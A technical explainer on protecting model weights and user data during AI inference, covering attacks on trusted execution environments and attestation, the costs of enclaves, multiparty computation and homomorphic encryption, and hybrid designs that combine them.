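A host with the signing key can copy the fingerprint of the program that both owners audited into a report and sign it. It can do this on any computer, with no enclave running. The company's key server then releases the weight key to the host, and the hospital encrypts its scan for the host. Auditing the source code doesn't help, because the host never runs the audited program. The host can also sign false diagnoses.

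Intel's design concentrates this risk because both SGX and TDX rely on one Intel-signed component, which holds a certification key for the machine and uses it to approve the keys that sign attestations. Chuang and colleagues extracted the certification key and approved signing keys of their own. A network that admits any machine with a valid attestation would accept attestations forged with these keys, no matter how many of its other hosts are honest. Intel can revoke a key it knows is stolen, but it may not learn of the theft.

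Some networks also give every host the same secret. Secret Network, for example, keeps one master key in the enclaves of all its validators. Chuang and colleagues obtained this key by extracting a single node's private key, without using a forged attestation, and that exposed the whole network's confidential data.

### How the damage reaches the GPU

NVIDIA's protected GPUs produce their own attestations. Once Chuang and colleagues could forge the processor's attestation, they could present a genuine GPU attestation from a different computer as if it came from theirs, even though that GPU was not doing the work. They did not have to break the GPU to do this.

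A user normally relies on the program in the processor's enclave to collect the report from the GPU actually in use. If that enclave is fake, nothing ties the two chips together. The researchers showed this with two applications built on dstack: a tool for hosting coding notebooks and a front end for a language model. Both passed NVIDIA's check while running without enclave protection.

The Targon network's start-up and repeat checks similarly rely on Intel's signature. A host with a stolen Intel key could in principle pass these checks, unlock the disk and read the weights and prompts that later reach the machine.

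### What the chip makers and cloud users reply

When a flaw lies in firmware or other updatable code, Intel issues a fix and changes what attestation accepts as up to date. Intel's *Platform Security Guidance* calls this a trusted computing base recovery. The process does not cover the memory attacks. Intel (2025) said of WireTap and Battering RAM that its server memory encryption offers limited confidentiality against physical attackers and no protection against tampering or the replay of old data, so it did not plan to list a vulnerability in the public CVE catalogue. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) left that position unchanged, and Intel has indicated that no microcode update can alter the encryption engine. AMD took the same position in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and plans no mitigations.

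Companies that run enclaves in the cloud mostly accept this. Flashbots, the research organisation behind BuilderNet, says that its production system runs only in approved cloud environments, and that a forged attestation would not get past its list of permitted IP addresses. *TEEs Are The Worst They'll Ever Be*, a post on the Flashbots forum, says that most deployers chose the cloud to keep attackers away from the hardware.

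In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, the security expert Schneier (2025) objects that physical access is exactly the threat enclaves should cover. Cloud customers bought enclaves so that they would not have to trust the cloud provider. If they now rely on the provider's guards, they must trust the provider again, though they are still protected from other customers and many software attacks. De Meulemeester and colleagues list the people who could get to a server inside a guarded building: technicians, contractors, anyone who handles it during delivery, and officials with a legal order.

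Guards also do nothing against attacks that need only software, and 2026 brought several against AMD's chips:

- *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how software can extract the seed behind the attestation keys of AMD's EPYC Milan processors.
- In September, *Mior* (2026) showed that a malicious hypervisor can read and change the memory of a protected virtual machine, or forge valid attestations.
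- *SKYFALL*, made public in November, lets privileged software recover data from protected virtual machines through traces left in the processor's cache. AMD assigned it a CVE number.

A cloud administrator could use attacks of this kind without entering the server room.

### Proving where a machine stands

Attestation shows which program is running but not where the machine is. The Ritual employee gives the example of Google, which publishes the firmware for its protected virtual machines, so anyone can start it in a basement and get a TDX attestation that looks like one from a Google data centre. A related problem appeared in July 2026. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden and colleagues found that an attacker can divert a connection meant for a genuine enclave to a compromised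 machine. They tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented the attack.

The main fix is an endorsement, a signed statement about who controls a particular machine. It works against stolen keys because a forged attestation still carries the identity of the processor the key came from, so a forger who compromised a machine at home cannot show that a trusted data centre endorsed it. But an endorsement can't stop an insider from attacking an endorsed machine on site.

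| Repair | Who vouches for the machine | Status in 2026 | Who can still join |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider's signature | Amazon or Microsoft | Available | Anyone who rents from that provider |
| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement | Any hosting company that signs for its own processors | Specification published; tools not released in the first half of the year | Customers of the hosting companies that the network trusts |
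| Proof of Cloud | Witnesses who check the hardware | Early operation | Hosts whose machines a witness has checked |
| Allowlist | The network's managers or members | In use | Hosts that they approve |

In the Ritual employee's assessment, Amazon's Nitro has the simplest attestation, but it does not encrypt memory as Intel's and AMD's enclaves do, so it does not protect against an Amazon insider with physical access. Microsoft's Azure endorses its machines, but the hardware attests a layer of Microsoft's own software, and customers cannot confirm that the running software matches its published source code. Google had no such endorsement for ordinary TDX or SEV-SNP machines but was reportedly working on one.

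Platform Ownership Endorsement would let smaller firms act as endorsers. The operator signs an identifier that appears in the machine's attestations, thereby claiming to control that processor. A factory reset changes the identifier and invalidates old endorsements, so an operator can recover after a theft. The scheme would let a network accept machines from hosting companies such as OVH as easily as from Amazon, and spread its machines over more countries. AMD has not announced an equivalent.

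An anonymous host gains little by signing for its own machine, because the signature only confirms that the machine belongs to a stranger whom the model owner and data owner already distrust. The network still needs a list of trusted signers, and whoever keeps the list decides who can join.

Proof of Cloud does not rely on the operator's signature. Secret, NEAR, Oasis and Nillion announced a joint effort on it after TEE.fail. People currently verify each processor in person, which is slow. The alliance plans a second level that would use the method in *Proof of Cloud* (2025), which cross-checks the enclave's identity against a separate security chip. It had not deployed this level when the Ritual post appeared.

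WireTap recommends against letting arbitrary parties join as trusted nodes, and every network that published a response to the attacks either already had admission controls or added them. Secret Network now lets machines on Azure join automatically, while other machines need prior approval or a vote. A commenter on the Ritual post argued that a network could stay decentralised if its existing members voted on newcomers. That might spread control over many people, but a new host would still need their permission.

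### New hardware

The hardware available by December 2026 does not remove the problem. Intel's newer Xeon processors offer an optional memory mode with cryptographic integrity checks, which helps against attacks such as Battering RAM. De Meulemeester and colleagues could still forge the attestation of their own virtual machine with this mode switched on. In October 2026 Intel announced that it would drop SGX after its coming Diamond Rapids processors and concentrate on TDX, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*. TEE.fail and DDRop both work against TDX, so moving to it does not solve the problem of physical attacks. AMD announced tamper-resistant chips in November, according to TechPowerUp's *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems*, but these belong to its Versal line, not the EPYC server processors that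 run SEV-SNP.

The Flashbots forum post attributes the gap to weak demand. Stronger memory protection has existed for years, but the main buyers would not give up more than a few percent of performance for it. Networks of strangers might accept a larger slowdown, but they would have to persuade a chip maker to build a product for them. The Trustless TEE Initiative is instead working on open designs, including a signing chip that recreates its key from tiny variations in the silicon, which probing tends to destroy. The Ritual employee expects such hardware to take years.

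### More hosts, more places to steal from

Running a model on many machines makes cheating easier to catch, because a single honest host can expose a false answer by returning a different one. It also weakens confidentiality, since each host that holds the weights is another place to steal them. If each host independently has a 1% chance of breaking its enclave, the chance that at least one of 100 hosts does so is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

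Endorsements lower the 1% but reduce how many people can take part. They also do not protect against a government that can compel the operator. The Ritual employee notes that in 2023 US authorities issued more than 11,000 national security letters, which are secret demands for records. If each host holds a complete copy of the weights, an order against one operator may be enough to obtain them. Splitting the secret with multiparty computation would prevent this, but it would slow answers and increase network traffic.

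## What does each technique cost when used alone?

An enclave typically slows a language model by a few percent to a third. Homomorphic encryption and multiparty computation make it thousands of times slower, and in one recent system more than 100,000 times slower. Published timings come from different models, machines and networks, so a comparison between two of them can easily be off by a factor of ten.

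### Enclaves

In *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), Chrapek, Copik and colleagues ran Meta's Llama 2 language models, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, on Intel servers. They compared SGX and TDX enclaves with an ordinary virtual machine and with the bare machine, which let them separate the overhead of the enclave from that of virtualisation. They also ran the 7-billion-parameter model on NVIDIA H100 GPUs rented from Microsoft's Azure, with and without the GPUs' protected mode.

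On a single processor, with 1,024 input tokens and 128 output tokens, SGX added about 5–6% overhead and TDX about 6–11% compared with the bare machine. Virtualisation alone added 2–5%. Every set-up still produced tokens faster than the researchers' estimate of human reading speed, 200 milliseconds per word. The protected H100 lost 4–8% of its throughput (tokens produced per second across all requests).

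The 70-billion-parameter model does not fit in one processor's memory, and running it across two raised the overhead to 12–24% for TDX and as much as 230% for SGX. Data moving between the processors has to be encrypted, and the enclave drivers often placed data in the wrong processor's memory.

Chrapek and colleagues also priced the 7-billion-parameter model, using Google Cloud's rates for the processors. A protected GPU cost up to twice as much per million tokens as a protected processor when the server handled few requests at once, but the two cost the same at 128 simultaneous requests. A small model with light traffic may therefore not need a GPU.

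Much of a trusted execution environment's overhead is fixed per step, so its share of the running time shrinks as each step does more work. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, found that the processor takes about 12 microseconds longer to submit each job to a protected B200 GPU, because the command channel is encrypted. They then imitated one step of a language model, which consists of 181 jobs. Sending the jobs one at a time took 6.4 milliseconds with protection and 2.6 without, while bundling them into one submission took 2.59 milliseconds with protection and 2.50 without. The arithmetic inside the GPU ran at almost full speed either way.

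A fixed delay of half a millisecond adds 20% to a step of 2.5 milliseconds but only 2% to a step of 25. Larger models, longer prompts and larger batches (groups of requests processed together) lengthen the step without adding many jobs. But size stops helping once the model no longer fits on one chip, because the GPUs then have to encrypt the traffic between them. Asad and Grunseid measured an overhead of about 3% for a model with 229 billion parameters on eight GPUs, and 10–13% for training.

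Both authors work for the vendor Confidential.ai, and their best figures of 1–3% apply to carefully tuned software, while standard software lost 30–40%. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found that protection lengthened response times on a single GPU by about 21% for Mistral-7B and 27–30% for Qwen3-30B-A3B. The Qwen model is larger but uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for each token, so it does less arithmetic per step. Its greater slowdown is consistent with protection adding a fixed overhead. *EnclaveX* (2026) found the same pattern on the newer H200. A host that has not tuned its software should probably plan for a loss of 20–30%.

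### Why multiparty computation is slow

The usual benchmark figures for cryptographic inference are now old. PUMA, a three-machine MPC system from 2023, needed about five minutes per token for LLaMA-7B. BumbleBee, a two-party system presented at a conference in 2025, needed about eight. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, still report that cryptographic inference takes hundreds of seconds per token. PUMA and BumbleBee ran on CPUs, so their times can't be compared directly with newer results from GPUs.

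Like most two-party systems, BumbleBee multiplies matrices with homomorphic encryption and uses MPC for everything else. The MPC steps account for most of the communication. Two hosts can add secret shares without exchanging messages, as in the earlier pixel example, but they must communicate to check whether the hidden number is above a threshold, because neither can tell from its own share. Language models need comparisons and similar operations in every layer to compute activation functions and turn scores into probabilities.

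Liu, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Networks for High-Performance Distributed Trust*, describe two ways to do this, which strain the network differently:

- **Secret sharing** requires a round of messages for every multiplication that depends on an earlier one. If a round trip takes 80 milliseconds, 1,000 successive rounds take 80 seconds, however little data the parties send.
- **Garbled circuits** need few rounds. One party encrypts the whole calculation as a circuit of logic gates and sends it to the other, at 32 bytes for each AND gate.

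Comparing two 32-bit numbers takes about 32 AND gates, or roughly one kilobyte of traffic. GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, has 12 layers and computes 3,072 activation values per token in each layer. A 64-token input therefore produces about 2.4 million values, and one comparison for each would require 2.4 gigabytes of traffic. Newer protocols need less. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *EncFormer*, report one gigabyte for the same model and input, counting only the MPC protocols for the activation functions and for turning scores into probabilities. Switching between HE and MPC added about a tenth more traffic in their test of a similar model.

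Another approach is to prepare correlated randomness in advance. *FuseFSS* (2026) does this with two servers, each with a GPU, and reports the time and storage for preparation separately from the online time. Every inference uses up fresh randomness, so the host has to do both the preparation and the online work. *Towards Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference via Covariant Obfuscation* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the offline overhead of Sigma, an earlier system of this type, as "massive".

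MPC is fastest when the machines share a fast local network. Liu and colleagues sped up a widely used secret-sharing framework about tenfold by redesigning it for such a network. They point out, though, that if both machines are in one cloud data centre, a malicious employee could read the memory of both. They propose placing the parties' machines close together but under separate control. Hosts in a decentralised network usually can't do that, because their machines are scattered across the internet.

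### Why homomorphic encryption is slow

HE requires no messages during the computation, but Liu and colleagues estimate that it needs at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much computation as MPC.

Most HE systems for language models use the CKKS scheme, which packs thousands of numbers into one ciphertext and computes on them all at once. CKKS can only add, multiply and shift the numbers, so other operations must be approximated with polynomials. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), who built Themis, an open-source HE system for Llama 3, explain that a polynomial has to cover the full range of possible inputs. A few unusually large values inside the model widen that range, so the host must use a more complicated polynomial for every number. The extra successive multiplications make bootstrapping necessary sooner.

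Kanpak and Unat (2026), in *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding*, measured how long bootstrapping takes when GPT-2 small runs under homomorphic encryption. Their system can do 13 successive multiplications between bootstraps, and each bootstrap takes 368 milliseconds on an H100. Generating one token takes 544 seconds, of which about 395 are spent on 1,072 bootstraps.

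Better software could reduce the 544 seconds considerably. *Cerium* (Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues, 2025) ran a bootstrap in 19.5 milliseconds on the same type of GPU. At that speed, the total would fall to roughly 170 seconds, though the two systems use different settings and the faster bootstrap may not work in the slower system.

Bootstrapping does not always take the most time. In *MOAI* (2026), one layer of Llama-3-8B takes about 24 seconds of GPU time per token, 18 of them spent multiplying by the weights. In *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026), a layer of the same model takes 3 seconds, more than half of it spent on bootstrapping. Much of the difference comes from how each system arranges the numbers inside the ciphertexts.

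The model's weights also become much larger. The weights of Llama-3-8B take up about 16 gigabytes in an ordinary 16-bit format, but 112 terabytes in a form that can be multiplied with ciphertexts, even though they are not encrypted. Jayashankar and colleagues compress this to just under one terabyte, which is still far more than a GPU can hold, so their system repeatedly loads weights from the server's main memory.

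### The best results of 2026

BERT-base, a small text-classification model from 2018, allows the fairest comparison because many groups have tested it on 128 tokens. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) has the fastest times on this test, using software that automatically divides encrypted computation among GPUs.

| System | Technique | Hardware and network | Time for one input |
|---|---|---|---|
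| No protection | None | One A100 | Under 0.01 seconds |
| THOR (2025) | HE | One A100 | 602 seconds |
| Jayashankar and colleagues | HE | One A100 | 66 seconds |
| You and colleagues | HE | One A100 | 25 seconds |
| You and colleagues | HE | Eight H100s | 4.9 seconds |
| Zhu and colleagues | HE and MPC | A100; 1 Gbps, 0.3 ms round trip | 2.1 minutes |
| Zhu and colleagues | HE and MPC | A100; 100 Mbps, 80 ms round trip | 8.9 minutes |

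HE on a single A100 is now about 24 times faster than it was in 2025 and has overtaken Zhu and colleagues' mixture of HE and MPC. When Zhu and colleagues ran both approaches with the same HE software, the mixture was 3.5 times faster than THOR on a local network. Much of HE's recent gain therefore comes from better GPU code, which might also speed up the mixture.

Figures for older systems are less reliable. For BOLT, another two-party system, Jayashankar and colleagues report 91 seconds on a local network, while Zhu and colleagues report 15.5 minutes for the same model and input length. The two groups probably assumed different setups.

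For Llama-3-8B, You et al. process a 128-token prompt in 21.6 seconds on eight RTX PRO 6000 GPUs, or 85.3 seconds on one. They cite 20 seconds for Sylph, a specialised system. Jayashankar et al. take 43 seconds on eight B200 GPUs, compared with 0.02 seconds on one B200 without encryption. These times cover only processing the prompt and generating the first token of the answer.

Writing the rest of the answer is harder. Yu and colleagues estimate 1.61 minutes per token on one A100, for a 64-token prompt and 512 tokens in total. They added up the measured times of the parts instead of running the whole model. Their system doesn't choose the next token under encryption, so the user's computer must decrypt each result, pick the token and send it back. Kanpak and Unat let the user go offline by having the host choose the token without seeing it. They estimate that bootstrapping alone would take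 26 minutes per token for Llama-3-8B.

### A 100-token answer

GPT-2 small is the best model for a worked example because both time and traffic figures are available. Zhu and colleagues give 1.6 minutes per pass with a 64-token input on the fast network, so generating 100 tokens (a short paragraph) at one pass each takes 160 minutes. Kanpak and Unat report 4,630 seconds for the prompt and first token and 544 seconds for each of the other 99, a total of 58,486 seconds, or about 16 hours.

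| Technique | Time per token | Time for 100 tokens | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection, one A100 | 4.2 milliseconds | 0.4 seconds | A few kilobytes |
| Enclave, assuming a 2.4-fold slowdown | 10 milliseconds | 1 second | A few kilobytes |
| HE and MPC, 1 Gbps | 1.6 minutes | 2.7 hours | About 100 gigabytes |
| HE and MPC, 100 Mbps with 80 ms round trips | 6 minutes | 10 hours | About 100 gigabytes |
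| HE, one H100 | 9 minutes | 16 hours | About 0.4 gigabytes, plus keys |

The enclave row uses the worst case from Asad and Grunseid's experiment because GPT-2 small does little work per step. The HE and MPC rows are calculated as if every pass needed the same resources. In practice, the text grows with each token, which would increase the resources needed, while reusing earlier results would reduce them.

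The HE traffic figure is an estimate. For each token of the answer, the host returns a list with one entry per vocabulary item, which takes four ciphertexts of at least one megabyte each. The user must also send the host a set of evaluation keys, which Jayashankar and colleagues put at 10–50 gigabytes for machine learning. The host can reuse these keys, so later answers need much less traffic.

The same calculation for models of 7 or 8 billion parameters gives about 8 hours with PUMA, 13 hours with BumbleBee and 2.7 hours with Yu and colleagues' system. In the enclaves that Chrapek and colleagues tested, Llama 2 7B would take less than 20 seconds. With HE, a user can at least send a prompt in the evening and collect the answer the next day, without staying connected as two-party MPC requires.

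### When the host is a third party

Most of these systems assume the model owner is also the host. Fan and colleagues state that they do not protect the weights, and Kanpak and Unat, Yu and colleagues, and Jayashankar and colleagues let the server read the weights. Zhu and colleagues' protocol also runs between a user and a server that holds the model. In the hospital example, the company would have to run the model on GPUs it trusts.

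Encrypting the weights as well would make HE slower and increase its storage. On an A100, Zhu and colleagues measured 2.65 milliseconds for multiplying two ciphertexts, about seven times the 0.36 milliseconds for multiplying a ciphertext by an unencrypted number. Storage would increase even more. Jayashankar and colleagues shrink the weights by exploiting repeated patterns, which encryption would hide. Storage would probably return to 112 terabytes and then double, because a ciphertext consists of two polynomials instead of one.

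MPC can handle three owners if several hosts hold shares of both the weights and the scan, as in PUMA. Multiplying by the weights then also requires the hosts to exchange messages, because no host has the weights in plaintext. Any two of PUMA's three hosts could collude to recover both the weights and the scan, and in a permissionless network one person could register all three.

All the cryptographic timings above assume semi-honest parties, so they leave out the extra cost of guarding against false answers.

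### Where cryptography alone is already usable

Cryptography alone works for small models that give a single answer per input. *GPU-Accelerated Secure Inference for Drug–Target Interaction Prediction* (2026) describes one that predicts how drugs interact with proteins, run by two servers over a 1 Gbps link. Each prediction takes about 9.5 milliseconds in batches of 1,024, excluding preparation, and the accuracy matches that of the unencrypted model. Sending data takes 8.6 of those milliseconds, so a faster GPU would barely help.

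Jayashankar and colleagues use homomorphic encryption (HE) to classify a 32 × 32 pixel image in 0.3 seconds on eight B200 GPUs without losing accuracy. A chest scan is much larger, and they note that even medium-sized image models need hundreds of gigabytes of memory under HE.

Jayashankar and colleagues suggest using encrypted language models for tasks where a delay of tens of seconds doesn't matter, such as predicting genetic disease, finding relevant documents for a lawsuit, checking bank transactions for money laundering and looking for security flaws in private code. Some of these tasks may involve too much data, however. At You and colleagues' fastest speed for BERT-base, processing a million documents would take eight H100s 57 days, and each document could be at most 128 tokens long, or about 100 words. A hospital that checks 500 short patient notes a day would need the same machines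 for about 40 minutes a day.

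## How can homomorphic encryption and an enclave be combined?

A broken enclave exposes both the weights and the scans, while homomorphic encryption (HE) on its own usually protects only the scans. To combine the two, researchers have had the enclave run the whole encrypted computation, hold the decryption key while an ordinary machine computes, or only refresh ciphertexts whose noise has grown too large. What an attacker learns by breaking the enclave depends mostly on who holds the HE secret key.

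### Running the HE program inside the enclave

*Combining homomorphic encryption with trusted execution environment* (Drucker and Gueron, 2017) proposed the combination for cloud databases. A longer version, *Achieving trustworthy Homomorphic Encryption by combining it with a Trusted Execution Environment* (2018), describes a company that stores its employees' salaries in the cloud, encrypted with a scheme that can add hidden numbers but not multiply them together. An insider at the cloud provider cannot read a salary but can double it by squaring the ciphertext. The insider can also add copies of a real salary to a department's total, so that the chief executive who decrypts it sees a plausible but wrong figure. Authentication tags, which reveal unauthorised changes, don't solve this alone, because the cloud needs the tagging key to make new tags whenever it updates or adds up the data.

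Drucker and Gueron gave the tagging key to an Intel SGX enclave and left the decryption key with the company. The enclave guarantees that the right program added up the right rows, and the encryption keeps the salaries secret even if the enclave fails. Adding up salaries this way took 1.7 times as long as with HE or SGX alone. The slowdown is mild, but their scheme handles only sums. Fully homomorphic encryption has much more overhead, which Cachin and Schiavoni (2025) consider impractical even for adding up private inputs when the dataset is large.

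Natarajan, Loveless and colleagues (2023), in *Chex-Mix*, applied the idea to running a model, where the weights are a second secret. HE protects the scan, while the enclave protects the weights and guarantees that the model ran correctly. In the hospital example, the exchange works like this:

1. The company encrypts the weights with an ordinary key and gives the file to the host.
2. The host starts an enclave containing the HE program. The company checks its attestation and sends it the key to the weights.
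3. The hospital generates an HE key pair, keeps the secret key and sends the enclave the encrypted scan.
4. The enclave decrypts the weights and runs the model on the scan, which stays encrypted throughout.
5. The enclave returns the encrypted diagnosis with an attestation covering the program and a fingerprint of the weights.
6. The hospital checks the attestation and only then decrypts the diagnosis.

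The company does not need to run its own server. In an ordinary enclave, the hospital has to audit the company's program in case it copies scans out. Here the program handles only encrypted scans, so Natarajan and colleagues can let the company keep its software secret as well as its weights. The hospital then has to trust the company about what the program computes, so it risks a wrong diagnosis but not a leaked scan.

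The fingerprint of the weights matters because attestation normally covers the program but not the data it loads. Viand and colleagues point out that a server could swap in a worse model after a customer has tested the original on examples with known answers. If the company commits to a fingerprint before the test, the hospital can check that every later diagnosis came from the same weights.

### What a broken enclave exposes

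If the host breaks this enclave, it gets the weights but not the scan, because the HE key never left the hospital.

A host that can forge attestations can still attack the hospital's key, because it can again send crafted ciphertexts as replies. The scans then stay secret only as long as the hospital's actions, such as ordering a second scan, do not reveal how the replies decrypt. Changing the key for every scan would help, but the hospital would have to upload many gigabytes of new evaluation keys each time.

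The case for this design therefore depends on the enclave's integrity. *FHE in TEE*, which describes an open-source framework for this kind of system, argues, as Viand and colleagues do, that integrity has held up better than confidentiality, though it mentions an attack that caused faults by lowering the processor's voltage. The newer memory attacks weaken this view, because Battering RAM lets the host write to protected memory and DDRop feeds the processor old data. SGX still checked memory for both kinds of tampering when Drucker and Gueron proposed the design.

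Collusion achieves less when the two are combined. Even together, the company and the host cannot read the scan, since neither has the key. The hospital and the host cannot extract the weights from a working enclave, as long as the program prevents the noise in the reply from leaking them. The hospital can see this noise because it can decrypt the reply, and the noise depends on the weights.

In the toy scheme with the key 101, suppose the hospital encrypts 1 as 710, using the small number 3, and the enclave multiplies it by a secret weight of 5. The result is 3,550, which is 15 more than 35 × 101. The hospital should learn only that the answer is 1, because 15 is odd. But it chose the 3, so it can divide 15 by 3 to find the weight. The enclave can prevent this by adding a random even number to the result. Adding 22 changes the 15 to 37, which is still odd, but dividing by 3 no longer reveals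 the weight. Cryptographers call this protection circuit privacy, and Viand and colleagues require it in their design for servers with private inputs.

If the host alters the program, the attestation no longer matches and the hospital discards the reply without decrypting it, but the host can still refuse to run the program.

### The cost of HE in an enclave

Measured slowdowns range from a few percent to more than tenfold. Natarajan and colleagues ran their system on a confidential computing machine in Microsoft's Azure cloud and reported high efficiency and little communication. But *vFHE* (2023) found that multiplying encrypted matrices inside an AMD SEV enclave added far more than 1,000% to the time HE took alone.

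*FHE in TEE* attributes the slowdown to the enclave's limited memory and its reduced set of standard software. It lets the host's ordinary processor do some of the work and has the enclave check the results. HE ciphertexts consist of polynomials, and checking a product of polynomials is much easier than computing it. Suppose the enclave wants the product of 2x + 3 and 4x + 1, and the host replies 8x² + 15x + 3. The enclave picks a random value, say x = 5. The two factors give 13 × 21 = 273, but the host's polynomial gives 278, so the reply is wrong; the correct product is 8x² + 14x + 3. A wrong answer could match by luck, but this is very unlikely with large numbers and random choices. *vFHE* uses a different check, a blind hash, which cut the overhead to about 4% for matrices of size 64.

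When the model has a separate owner, outsourcing the enclave's multiplications to the host's processor exposes the model. Most of the work in a neural network is multiplying ciphertexts by weights, and the host needs the weights to do it. The scan stays secret, but the enclave no longer hides the model. A program for three owners could safely outsource only the steps that involve no readable weights, such as squaring a ciphertext.

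Drean, Jepsen and colleagues (2024), in *Teaching an Old Dog New Tricks*, accept this limitation and build an enclave that guarantees integrity only. Their system, Argos, works as follows:

- All the user's data in the enclave is encrypted, so the only secret on the server is the key that signs attestations. Argos keeps this key in a TPM, a small security chip separate from the processor.
- A hostile program on the same processor therefore finds no key in the processor's caches or main memory. This blocks the software side channels that have undermined other enclaves.
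- The user can send encrypted data without checking anything first. The TPM signs one record of the whole exchange at the end, and the user checks it before decrypting.

Argos added 3% to the time for HE, whereas a cryptographic proof of correct execution multiplies the computation HE requires by 10,000 to a million. Argos's developers found it 80 times faster than earlier work that used SGX for the same purpose. It runs on most ordinary processors made since 2008.

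Argos does not hide the program or the weights, so it suits a company that hosts its own model or a model with public weights. It is less suitable for a machine owned by a stranger, because Drean and colleagues leave physical attacks out of their threat model. Tapping the memory wires would reveal only ciphertexts and weights, but a host that alters memory could falsify the diagnosis and try again to learn the hospital's key.

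Running HE on a GPU in its protected mode may be a simpler way to reduce the overhead. Jayashankar and colleagues' HE software lets the server read the weights, but running it inside a protected virtual machine with protected GPUs would hide them from the host. The software keeps reloading weights from main memory, though, and all of that traffic would have to be encrypted.

According to *Verifiable Privacy-Preserving Computing* (2023), running HE in an enclave is faster than using a zero-knowledge proof, but it is unclear how an outsider could check the attestation efficiently or long afterwards. An insurer disputing a diagnosis two years later, for example, might have to trust the hospital's account of it.

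### Giving the enclave the key

HE programs need a lot of memory. Njungle, Jahns and Kinsy (2026), in *Towards Deep Encrypted Training*, report a peak of 99 gigabytes for ResNet-20, a small image classifier, on a batch of 512 encrypted images. Common SGX processors once offered 128 megabytes of protected memory, and enclaves could not use GPUs. Liu and Zhang (2022), in *Towards Practical Privacy-Preserving Solution for Outsourced Neural Network Inference*, therefore move the computation out of the enclave and leave only the key inside. In the hospital example, their protocol runs like this:

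1. The company checks the enclave's attestation, then sends it an ordinary secret key and the model's layout, meaning the number and size of its layers.
2. The enclave generates an HE key pair that allows enough multiplications for this model. It keeps the secret key and sends the public key to the company.
3. The company encrypts its weights under the public key and uploads them to the host's ordinary memory.
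4. The hospital checks the attestation, sends the enclave an ordinary secret key of its own and receives the same public key.
5. The hospital encrypts the scan under the public key and uploads it to the host.
6. The host runs the model with both the weights and the scan encrypted, using its whole machine.
7. The host passes the encrypted diagnosis to the enclave, which decrypts it, re-encrypts it with the hospital's ordinary key and returns it.

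The host sees the model's layout but not its weights. Neither owner has the HE secret key, so neither can decrypt the other's data. This prevents the collusion that is possible when the company encrypts its weights under the hospital's key.

Liu and Zhang tested the encrypted computation on 28 × 28 pixel images of handwritten digits, using an ordinary 2.6 GHz Intel processor. The networks replace the usual activation function with squaring, which HE can compute directly.

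| Network | Images in the batch | Time for the batch | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 convolutional, 1 fully connected layer | 16 | 17 seconds | 1.1 seconds |
| 3 convolutional, 2 fully connected layers | 16 | 46 seconds | 2.9 seconds |
| 3 convolutional, 2 fully connected layers | 512 | 586 seconds | 1.1 seconds |
| 4 convolutional, 2 fully connected layers | 128 | 277 seconds | 2.2 seconds |

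A larger batch reduces the computation per image but makes everyone wait longer for an answer. The times cover the network's layers but not the enclave's work, which should be small, or image encryption, which takes about another 8 seconds for the five-layer network.

Encrypting the weights adds the most overhead. In these tests, multiplying two ciphertexts took five to seven times as long as multiplying a ciphertext by an unencrypted number, much as Zhu and colleagues found on a GPU. Encrypted weights also use so much memory that the method is realistic only for small models.

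Breaking the enclave also does severe damage in this design, because the host gets the HE secret key. The host can then decrypt the weights and every scan that any hospital has uploaded under that key, including copies it made months earlier.

The host may not even need to break the enclave. In step 7, the enclave decrypts whatever the host sends, without checking that it is the model's output. A host that poses as a hospital, or bribes one, could label some of the encrypted weights or another hospital's scan as a diagnosis, and the enclave would decrypt them and send them to the fake or bribed hospital. The enclave could reject anything too large to be a diagnosis, but the host could then steal the data a few numbers at a time. An honest hospital could also receive a false diagnosis without warning if the host skipped some layers to save time.

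One possible fix is to run step 6 in an integrity-only enclave such as Argos. The enclave with the key would then decrypt only results that carried a valid signature. This would add little to the running time, but it would give the host a second piece of hardware to attack.

### Refining a model while its owners are offline

*Integrating Homomorphic Encryption and Trusted Execution Technology* (Liu and Zhang, 2023) extends the protocol from running a model to training it further. The company uploads an encrypted model, and hospitals add encrypted, labelled scans from time to time. The host keeps improving the model while both owners are offline, which multiparty computation between the two owners would not allow.

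Noise is a bigger problem in training than in prediction. The weights stay fixed during prediction, so noise builds up only within a single pass. Each round of training changes the weights, and the new weights carry their noise into the next round. The host therefore periodically sends ciphertexts to the enclave, which decrypts them and re-encrypts the contents with little noise.

The refined model's accuracy improved more slowly than with ordinary training on the same unencrypted data, but at a comparable rate. The computation was much slower. Liu and Zhang used a single processor core and expect parallel processing and GPUs to make it much faster.

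### Using the enclave only to refresh ciphertexts

Re-encryption inside an enclave can also replace bootstrapping. Wang, Jiang and colleagues, in *Toward Scalable Fully Homomorphic Encryption Through Light Trusted Computing Assistance*, built a system for this called TEEFHE in 2019. It works like this:

1. The hospital checks the enclave's attestation and sends it the HE secret key and public key.
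2. The hospital sends the encrypted scan to the host's ordinary machine.
3. The host runs part of the model on the encrypted scan and keeps an estimate of the noise.
4. Before the noise grows too large, the host sends the ciphertext to the enclave.
5. The enclave decrypts it, encrypts the contents again and returns a fresh ciphertext.
6. The host repeats steps 3 to 5 until the model has finished, then sends the encrypted diagnosis to the hospital.

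In the toy scheme, the host's earlier ciphertext for 0 was 863,360, with noise of 12. Multiplying it by 914, an encryption of 1 with noise of 5, raised the noise to 60 and gave the wrong answer. Now the enclave first decrypts 863,360, finds 0 and encrypts it again as 2 + 9 × 101 = 911, with noise of 2. The host then multiplies 911 by 914 and gets 832,654, which is 10 more than 8,244 × 101. Ten is even, so the result correctly decrypts to 0.

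The host must have the enclave refresh a ciphertext before noise corrupts the encrypted value. Otherwise, the enclave re-encrypts the wrong value, and the result can't be distinguished from a correct one.

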